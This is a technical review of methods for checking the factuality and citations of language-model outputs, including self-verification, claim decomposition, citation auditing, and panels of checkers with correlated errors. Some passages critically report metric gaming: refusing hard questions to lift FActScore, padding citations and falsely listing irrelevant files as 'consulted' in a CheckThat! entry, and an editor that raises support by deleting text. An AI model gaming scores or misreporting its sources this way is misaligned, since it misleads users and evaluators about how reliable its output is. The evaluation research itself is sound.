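*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method in which a model checks its own draft without searching. The model writes a draft, lists questions that could expose mistakes in it, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers disagree. One variant puts each question in a separate prompt without the draft, so the model can't copy its mistake. A model that wrote "finished in 1887" might answer "1889" when asked only for the date.

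This helps with slips but not with facts the model has learned wrongly, because a model that has learned the wrong date will probably give it both times. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers in fields such as engineering, where the facts are detailed and often change. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, similarly notes that agreement among repeated answers from one model is not independent evidence.

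*FActScore* (2023) turned claim-by-claim checking into a measurement. A language model splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker compares each with a chosen source, such as Wikipedia:

*score of an answer = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer*

FActScore is averaged only over the questions a model answers and doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by refusing hard questions or writing less.

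It also relies on three assumptions, stated in *OpenFActScore* (2025): nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. If the source is the open web, the first and third assumptions fail for the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, because people dispute what "designed by" covers and pages give different heights.

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), replaced the fixed source with Google Search. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question. It then searches for evidence on each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it.

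Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that human raters had already labelled, and it agreed with the raters on 72%. They then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76. The raters had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web, which may explain part of its advantage. The sample included only disagreements, so it left out any claims on which SAFE and the raters made the same mistake.

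### Citation agents, reviewers and auditors

Current products differ in what they use a separate pass to do. In Anthropic's research system, CitationAgent adds citations to finished reports using sources that other agents have already found, so its citations can only be as good as those sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early search agents tended to choose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic PDFs and personal blogs. A citation step at the end could have cited those pages accurately without making the report more reliable. Anthropic addressed the problem earlier, by adding advice on source quality to the agents' prompts.

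Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the CitationAgent contributes.

Microsoft gives the second pass more power. In March 2026 it added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports. According to gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft, and a second model reviews it. Microsoft combines models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewer considers whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation, and then produces an improved report. (A companion feature, Council, shows complete reports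 from two models side by side.)

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that researchers from Perplexity and several universities based on real requests. These are the gains over Microsoft's own Researcher with a single model:

| Component | Gain from Critique |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation quality | +3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

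Citation quality improved less, and Microsoft attributes that improvement to better use of the sources already found. The gains were statistically significant for every component and in eight of the ten subject areas. Microsoft also reports a total score 7.0 points higher than that of Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the DRACO paper. It gives the relative gain as 13.88%, so the totals must be about 57 and 50.

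Microsoft ran this test on its own product, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, but Researcher also uses OpenAI models, and a judge may give higher scores to writing from a related model. The two largest gains were in analysis and presentation, so Critique seems to edit at least as much as it checks facts.

The CheckThat! competition of 2026 allows a closer look at the auditing of citations. Each team's system received 1,158 claims, with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers and an average of 7.8 source articles per claim, and had to write a full fact-checking article about each. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write the articles and then an entailment model to audit the citations in three passes:

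1. It deletes citations to pages outside the supplied sources.
2. For each factual sentence without a citation, it finds the three most similar passages and adds a citation if the entailment model gives a passage a score above 0.5 for supporting the sentence.
3. Where a sentence has several citations, it removes one if the others still support the sentence and the entailment score changes by no more than 0.05.

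If a sentence has only one citation, none of these passes removes that citation for failing to support the sentence. Qwen reviews its own draft in an earlier step that is supposed to find such errors, but this step runs only when the draft has few citations or sources, or has a substantial factual sentence without a citation.

The organisers scored the articles on citation precision and recall, on how many supplied sources they cited, and on how well they matched the articles by professionals. Their own baseline was GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt. The table compares it with SourceMinds and with DS@GT ARC, which came third of nine teams:

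| Score | GPT-5-mini baseline | SourceMinds | DS@GT ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.339 | 0.276 |
| Supplied sources cited | 0.329 | 0.394 | 0.902 |
| Match with professional article | 0.298 | 0.245 | 0.295 |
| Mean | 0.272 | 0.329 | 0.428 |

SourceMinds has clearly better citations than the baseline, but the audit may not explain the whole difference, because the system's writing prompt also requires a citation for every factual sentence. The organisers' scoring program also uses an entailment model, which gives an advantage to a system that uses one to select its citations.

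DS@GT ARC got a much higher mean mostly by citing nearly everything. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes a program that appends any source the article mentions but doesn't cite. The program also adds a sentence listing empty or apparently irrelevant files as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Nobody checks whether these citations support anything, but they count towards the share of sources cited, which makes up a quarter of the final score.

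### When splitting a draft into claims helps

FActScore and SAFE are based on the assumption that a checker does better with small claims than with whole sentences or answers. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by checking the same texts whole and in pieces, then combining the pieces' scores into one verdict. They split the texts with FActScore's method, which makes claims as small as possible, and with that of a later tool, VeriScore, which extracts fewer claims and only verifiable ones.

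The results below are for sentences from Wikipedia and longer answers from ChatGPT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Texts | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
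| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

AlignScore, the weakest checker, gained two points from FActScore's split on the Wikipedia sentences, but MiniCheck, which already did well on those sentences, lost nearly nine. On the longer answers, VeriScore's split raised both checkers' scores by about two points, while FActScore's finer split lowered GPT-4o-mini's by more than seven.

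Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but splitting and searching for every piece adds mistakes. If A is the checker's accuracy and E the share of cases that those mistakes spoil, splitting helps when:

*A(pieces) × (1 − E with splitting) > A(whole) × (1 − E without splitting)*

Suppose these mistakes spoil 15% of cases with splitting and 5% without it. If a weak checker's accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 75% on pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to about 64% once these mistakes are counted. If a strong checker's accuracy rises only from 88% to 92%, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 84% to 78%.

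The best number of claims to split a text into also depends on the text's length. Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

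Splitting a text into claims can add mistakes. A splitter may leave out context, write an ambiguous claim, break a simple fact into redundant pieces, or change the meaning. Two of these mistakes occurred with a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's method turned part of it into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore's method left out the sentence about those factors.

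A model can repair some of this damage by reviewing and correcting the claims before they are checked. When one did this for FActScore's claims, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than without splitting.

SAFE has a similar problem. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) checked the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single 19-sentence answer and found 39 of them faulty. They also compared several tools with human annotations on a benchmark of 400 answers. The average factuality score was 0.79 from the human annotators and 0.96 from SAFE. Wan and colleagues' own tool, which extracts claims from longer stretches of text and reads whole web pages instead of search snippets, gave 0.78 with about a ninth of the tokens. To save searches, though, it lets the model judge claims from memory when it is confident, a weakness it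 shares with Chain-of-Verification.

Each small claim also needs its own evidence. If a system searches for the whole sentence about the Eiffel Tower and gives the checker all the results for each of the three claims, the checker still has to find the passage about the antenna among passages about Koechlin, which is no easier than it was before the sentence was split.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter. People marked which sentences in the news coverage bore on each of 1,169 smaller claims and labelled each claim true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the whole rumour was true or false:

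| What Qwen3-14B received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence, and human labels | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims, each with matching evidence, and human labels | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims, each with matching evidence, without labels | 0.549 |

Only the third version was significantly better than leaving the rumour whole. Matching evidence without correct labels for the smaller claims gave slightly worse results than not splitting the rumour. A real system has to produce those labels itself. When Qwen did so on a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. Akhter and colleagues also found that, with matching evidence, abstaining on a smaller claim harmed the final verdict less than labelling it wrongly.

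A pipeline can avoid much of this trouble by splitting sentences only when necessary. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to mark the links a sentence makes between people, things and dates. If the links form one compact network, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. If the network is spread out or falls into separate parts, the checker judges the links one by one, with the full sentence as context.

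ElementCheck and VeriScore did equally well at telling supported sentences from the rest, with balanced accuracy of about 74% using GPT-4o-mini on 2,468 sentences that both tools covered. When they also had to separate contradicted claims from claims the evidence doesn't settle, ElementCheck did better (57.1% against 51.8%). It also used less than half as many tokens as SAFE.

### Raising support by deleting the text

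A system that both edits a draft and reports how well sources support it can cheat. As Gao, Dai and colleagues observe, an editor could replace the draft with any page it had retrieved and achieve perfect support, because every page supports itself. They therefore also measure preservation:

*preservation = intent kept (1 or 0) × (1 − characters changed ÷ original length)*

Human raters decide whether the edit completely keeps the original intent, and the score can't fall below zero. The table gives results for RARR and for EFEC, an older editor trained on Wikipedia. Both received the same evidence. "Supported" means the raters judged that the attached passages fully supported the sentence.

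| Draft | Editor | Sentences supported, before and after | Intent kept | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| PaLM, answers to factual questions | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% |
| PaLM, chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| PaLM, chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 84.6% |
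| LaMDA, replies in conversation | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| LaMDA, replies in conversation | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

When only support is measured, EFEC always scores highest. One draft named the judge who headed a commission on government pay in India and said that the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC cut this to one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014, which the evidence fully supported. RARR corrected the report's year to 2015 and kept everything else. The comparison puts EFEC at a disadvantage because its training data contained only single sentences, but it shows why someone must compare the new text with the old before counting a rise in support as an improvement.

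The drawback of RARR's caution is that it tends to keep claims for which it can't find a source. After its edits, more than half the sentences in each group still lacked full support. When Gao, Dai and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until sources supported everything in them, the answers still scored 88% on preservation of the author's meaning. Better searches and editing could therefore improve both support and preservation. Where no source turns up, a product can flag the sentence and let the reader decide, as long as it doesn't present the whole text as checked.

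### Searches that agree with the draft

The other objection is that a search query copied from the draft tends to bring up pages that make the same claim, so the check can confirm an error.

In an example from Gao, Dai and colleagues, a draft said that Georgia is called the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that agreed about California. A search for RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California.

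A better search can lower the preservation score. The system that found the newer article had to change the draft, while the system that found the article that agreed with the draft could leave the error in place. A sentence works well as a query mainly when the web contains a similar sentence. On PaLM's factual answers, questions scored 68.1 overall and sentences 67.8. When the search excluded Wikipedia, whose style PaLM's answers often resembled, questions scored 64.3 and sentences 60.3.

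A checker can instead ask neutral questions, such as "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", and search specifically for a contradiction or a later change. The peach example shows how searches for confirmation go wrong, but not how often they do.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a more targeted search helps. When GPT-4o-mini checked sentences against the top ten results of one search, it recognised 94.5% of the supported sentences but only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. With twenty results, it caught only 10.9% of the unsupported sentences. Adding a step that turns the unresolved parts of a sentence into new claims and searches for those separately raised this share to 52.0%, but lowered the share of supported sentences recognised to 88.9%. The checker may have missed so many unsupported sentences with the single search because it accepts too much, as well as because some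 pages echo the claim, but more results from the same search didn't improve detection.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards compared

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all but one method. It scored citations against lists of correct sources instead of checking whether each source supports its sentence. "Correctness" combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model finds. "Coverage" is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response.

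The fairest test of timing is between the two versions with ordinary retrieval, because they have the most in common:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
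| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (short factual claims) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards covered more of the correct sources on all four datasets, but correctness was lower on three. The more elaborate methods differed most on FEVER, where the one that cited while writing made no wrong citations but covered only 27% of the correct sources. The one that cited afterwards had 83% precision and 74% coverage.

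Two expert annotators also checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. The cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. At least one citation was invented or not among the dataset's sources in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where a wrong citation would be worse than a missing one. At these error rates, an 8-billion-parameter model would need further checks with either method.

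Saxena and colleagues also conclude that retrieval matters more than timing, and most of their results support this. When the model cited while writing, retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%. But on ALCE, the version that cited afterwards scored 88% without retrieval and 34% with it, which contradicts their statement that retrieval helped on every dataset. Their example prompt for that version has the model answer and insert the citations in a single response, so that version barely tests citing in a separate pass. The elaborate methods also differ in more than timing. The one that cites afterwards verifies its citations, which may account for part of its lead on ALCE (42% correctness against 21%).

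## The case for comparing several checkers

A fact-check stage with a single checker passes that checker's mistakes on to the reader unmarked. People who favour several checkers point out that different checkers fail on different claims. An entailment model that reads one sentence at a time can miss support spread over three sentences. A large language model can read all three together, but it may accept a claim because the claim appeared in its training data. A checker whose search returns only old pages will confirm that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall, while one that finds reports of the new antenna will reject the claim.

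Disagreement of that kind is useful even before anyone knows which checker is right. Few organisations can recheck every claim in a long report, but they may be able to recheck the ones on which two checkers disagree. A group of checkers also often includes at least one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Reaching the higher figure would require knowing which model to believe on each question.

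### Ways to combine verdicts

Majority vote is the simplest rule, and it always produces a verdict when an odd number of checkers choose between two labels. But it ignores the checkers' reasons, so two checkers relying on outdated pages about the tower will outvote one with a current page.

A more cautious rule is to abstain whenever the checkers disagree. This should prevent some wrong verdicts, but a single poor checker can turn many correct verdicts into "not enough information".

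A system can also have another model judge the verdicts, preferably with the passages they are based on. A judge given AP's article would have the explanation for why some pages give 324 metres and others 330. When the checkers agree, though, the judge has no disagreement to resolve, and it may make the same mistakes they do.

Microsoft's Council leaves the decision to the user. According to gauravanand, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model research the same request at the same time, and each writes a complete report with citations. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what only one of them found. According to Microsoft's help page, users can still read both reports in full, and the feature is available only to members of Frontier, an early-access programme.

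In Critique, by contrast, the second model revises the first model's draft, so the user gets one report and can't easily tell what the two models disagreed about. Council shows the disagreement but leaves the user to resolve it. The announcement includes test results only for Critique.

People who label claims for research also need a rule for combining verdicts, and theirs can be more discerning. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 1,913 claims from language models' answers to Japanese questions. If one annotator found that a source supported or refuted the claim and another found too little information, they kept the verdict that had evidence. They used a majority vote only when annotators had evidence on both sides. This rule also suits checkers that search separately, because one checker's failure to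 find a page is little reason to discount a page that another has found. The rule would be riskier with a language model that tends to attach irrelevant passages to confident verdicts.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three checkers label claims true or false and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of claims, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters do better than chance and vote independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

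If the three checkers are always wrong on the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one checker. If they give identical verdicts on half the claims and independent verdicts on the other half, the majority is right on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of claims.

Copying does even more damage to the idea that disagreement shows where to look. The last column of this table gives the share of the majority's mistakes that a person would find by reviewing every claim without a unanimous verdict:

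| How the checkers err | Majority right | All three agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Mistakes found by reviewing split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 52.0% | 1.5% | 92% |
| Copying half the time | 84.8% | 76.0% | 13.7% | 32% |
| Always together | 80.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |

When the checkers copy one another half the time, the vote keeps about half its benefit, but the reviewer misses two thirds of the mistakes.

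Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers that need not be equally good. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

*share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar mistakes. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1.

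A developer can therefore reduce shared mistakes by choosing more accurate checkers or less similar ones, but lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of lower similarity, and vice versa. Suppose the developer replaces the second checker with one that accepts 30% of false claims, and the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The share of false claims that both checkers accept falls only from 12% to 11.5%.

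### How often models make the same mistake

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, about six points below the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem on a task close to fact-checking. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one text entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli then converted the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

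*effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)*

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the figure above 2.6.

These are the panel's results on the main test, MNLI, and on three others. SNLI is another entailment test, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. The last column is Kohli's estimate of what a panel with the same error rates would score if its judges voted independently:

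| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt had almost no effect on the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation, and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped either. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even though one of them used the correct answers to set the weights.

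The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labelled claims for comparing checkers.

Kohli's items also included many on which people disagreed, where a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. But ambiguity explains only part of the correlation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

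An obvious way to reduce shared mistakes is to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this, because models from the same developer or with the same architecture made the same mistakes more often. It also found that accurate models shared more of their mistakes. If that continues, checkers will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

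In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models from the same developer was only 0.047 higher than between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, namely Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similar errors across developers in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

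Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy more thoroughly, with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters from five model families. For this comparison they used probes, which are small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

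The benefit was so small because, according to the formula, about half the overlap came from the error rates alone, and lower correlation doesn't affect that half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing particular pairs on labelled claims than by looking at who made the models.

### GauntletScore

The results so far come from simple votes and pairs. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a more elaborate combination in *GauntletScore*. They founded Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, and own shares in it.

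The system uses three models from different providers, which they call readers. Readers A and B are commercial "decision models", a type of model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Reader C is a slower and more expensive general-purpose model. A claim goes through five stages:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. The program divides the claim into parts and puts each part to the readers as a closed question.
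3. It stores every answer with the reader, the source and the strength of the evidence.
4. A fixed formula starts at even odds and adjusts them for each answer, with a limit on how much any one answer can count. Evidence with the same origin counts once, and a claim holds only if its parts hold.
5. Reader C also checks the claim unless A and B are both confident that the source supports it. A contradiction counts only if two readers find it, and a weighted vote settles other disagreements.

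Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 11 datasets where people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. On all 29,320 test claims, GauntletScore reached 79.51%. Reader A alone scored 1.66 points lower and Reader B 2.17 points lower, and both differences were statistically significant. The best single model on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, effectively tied with GauntletScore at 79.45%.

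Hobbs and Hinson ran Reader C alone on only 2,992 of the claims. These are the results on that sample:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

GauntletScore's lead over Reader C was 0.37 points, with a 95% interval from −0.66 to +1.37, so the test showed no clear difference. Kohli's panel didn't clearly beat its best member on any test either, and it did worse on three of the four. Combining readers did change the kind of mistakes made. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers find one, so it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than Reader C but let more unsupported ones through. A company that has to pay an expert to review each flagged claim might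 prefer this, but someone who wants to avoid false statements might not.

The lead over Readers A and B is also hard to attribute to their disagreements. GauntletScore adds Reader C, which was already at least as good as the others on the sample. It also splits claims into parts, while Hobbs and Hinson asked each reader alone about the whole claim. The largest gain came on AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, where GauntletScore beat Reader A by 9.3 points. GauntletScore got 15 claims right there that Reader A got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time, which a single reader could also do.

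Agreement between the two cheap readers had one benefit, which was to save a call to Reader C on a fifth of the test. When both were confident that the source supported a claim, the system stopped there, and this verdict was right on 98.7% of 5,911 claims. Lower cost may be the better argument for panels of small models in general. Hobbs and Hinson describe another system, RAIM, in which ten small open models scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at roughly 1/64 of the price.

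The test covers only part of the product. LLM-AggreFact supplies the documents, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off the web search and the weighing of several sources. They have released the verdict on every test claim, so others can confirm the score, but others can't rerun the system because Hobbs and Hinson keep the readers' names, the prompts and the code secret.

### How much checkers disagree in practice

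Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, used two checkers on claims that nobody had labelled. They sampled 2,000 claims from the output of Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that summarises discussions on Reddit. The checkers, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, compared each claim with the comments the answer quoted, comments it listed as sources but didn't quote, and the eight most similar comments it left out. A claim counted as unsupported if none of these supported it.

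MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and the judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. A system that acts when either checker flags a claim would therefore flag about 620 claims, and a system that requires both would flag about 170. A person should look at the 450 or so claims on which the checkers disagree, which make up more than a fifth of the sample.

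Both checkers flagged 8.7% of claims, whereas only about 3% would have got both flags if the flags were unrelated. This suggests that the checkers respond to something in common, but that may include a shared weakness, for example with loose paraphrases, as well as real errors. Goyal and colleagues point out that the true error rate can't be worked out from these figures. It could even fall outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, because the checkers can also be wrong about claims on which they agree.

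Agreement between the checkers depended heavily on the evidence. Their kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42 for comments quoted in the answer but only 0.09 for comments the answer left out. However, finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims with both MiniCheck (37.5%) and the judge (13.5%), so two checkers may give a usable comparison between topics even when their rates are far apart.

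### When abstaining makes things worse

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested the cautious rule on 2,035 labelled scientific and clinical claims. They paired an entailment model with each of three small language models in turn and gave both checkers the same five sentences from the source. The system returned the checkers' verdict if they agreed and abstained if they didn't.

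| Language model | Agreed with the entailment model | Wrong verdicts fixed by abstaining | Right verdicts overridden | Accuracy, alone and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.8% | 11 | 133 | 80.8% → 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 29 | 145 | 81.1% → 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 77 | 178 | 77.2% → 72.2% |

The rule made every model less accurate, partly because of how the researchers assembled the labels. They took 448 claims from the SciFact dataset and kept only those with evidence for or against them, so an abstention on any of these claims counts as an error. All 1,025 claims labeled "not enough evidence" came from a second dataset, CliniFact. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on the SciFact claims and only 1 to 3 points on the CliniFact claims, where abstaining is usually correct. With a different mix of claims, the same rule could look much better or worse.

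The entailment model was also a poor checker to pair with another. It scored each of the five sentences separately, and the program that combined the scores compared support with contradiction but left out the probability that a sentence did neither. In one case, 97% of the probability was for "neither", yet the program returned "support" because support slightly outweighed contradiction in the remaining 3%. The program gave a firm verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims on which it should have abstained.

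In 75% to 89% of the cases where the checkers disagreed, the language model had abstained and the entailment model had not, so the rule changed nothing. The rule mainly affected cases where the language model had given a firm verdict, and most of those verdicts were right.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against giving a weak checker a veto, but weaker evidence about combining two good checkers. On the SciFact claims, the entailment model was right 74.3% of the time, about as often as the language models. Across the whole test, it was also right on 153 to 190 claims that its partner got wrong. A rule that accounts for each checker's known weaknesses might recover some of these.

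Accuracy also counts abstaining on a supported claim as no better than calling it false. Many users would prefer the abstention, especially in medicine, but they would gain little from the rule here. Llama 3.1's "support" verdicts were right 87% of the time alone and 91% with the rule. Qwen3's were right 94% of the time either way.

### When people disagree too

Comparing checkers with people doesn't always show whether the checkers are right, because people can disagree too. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) asked two master's students in biotechnology and two recent language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to assess 100 automatic fact-checks of health claims. The students' agreement (kappa) was 0.265 on whether the verdict was correct, 0.391 on whether the evidence supported it, and 0.155 on whether the result was useful. Agreement among all four raters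 ranged from 0.105 to 0.276 on a similar scale.

The models' agreement with the students varied just as widely, with kappas from 0.107 to 0.653 for verdicts and evidence on cases where the students agreed with each other. Deka and Singh used the students' shared judgements as their main result and did not let the models break ties. That is a sensible precaution, but it excludes the cases on which the students disagreed (31 of the 100 for verdicts), which are probably the hardest.

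Two volunteers are too few to show how well medical experts would agree, but the result shows that a disputed claim needs someone with the right expertise and clear criteria, and that one more opinion may not resolve it.

### Wrong labels in the tests

The accuracy figures for combined checkers are based on the assumption that the human labels are right. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an analysis of checkers on LLM-AggreFact, lists this assumption as a limitation.

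*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. People then inspected the 344 examples where at least one model contradicted the label and three other model judges found nothing wrong with that model's reasoning. They concluded that 117 examples had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole collection) and another 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the answer depended on knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" can both mean Manchester United.

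This use of disagreement is practical because it let people find many faulty labels by reading a fifth of the examples. The method misses any wrong label that all four models agree with, so the real number of faulty labels may be higher. The inspectors also read the models' reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed some of their decisions.

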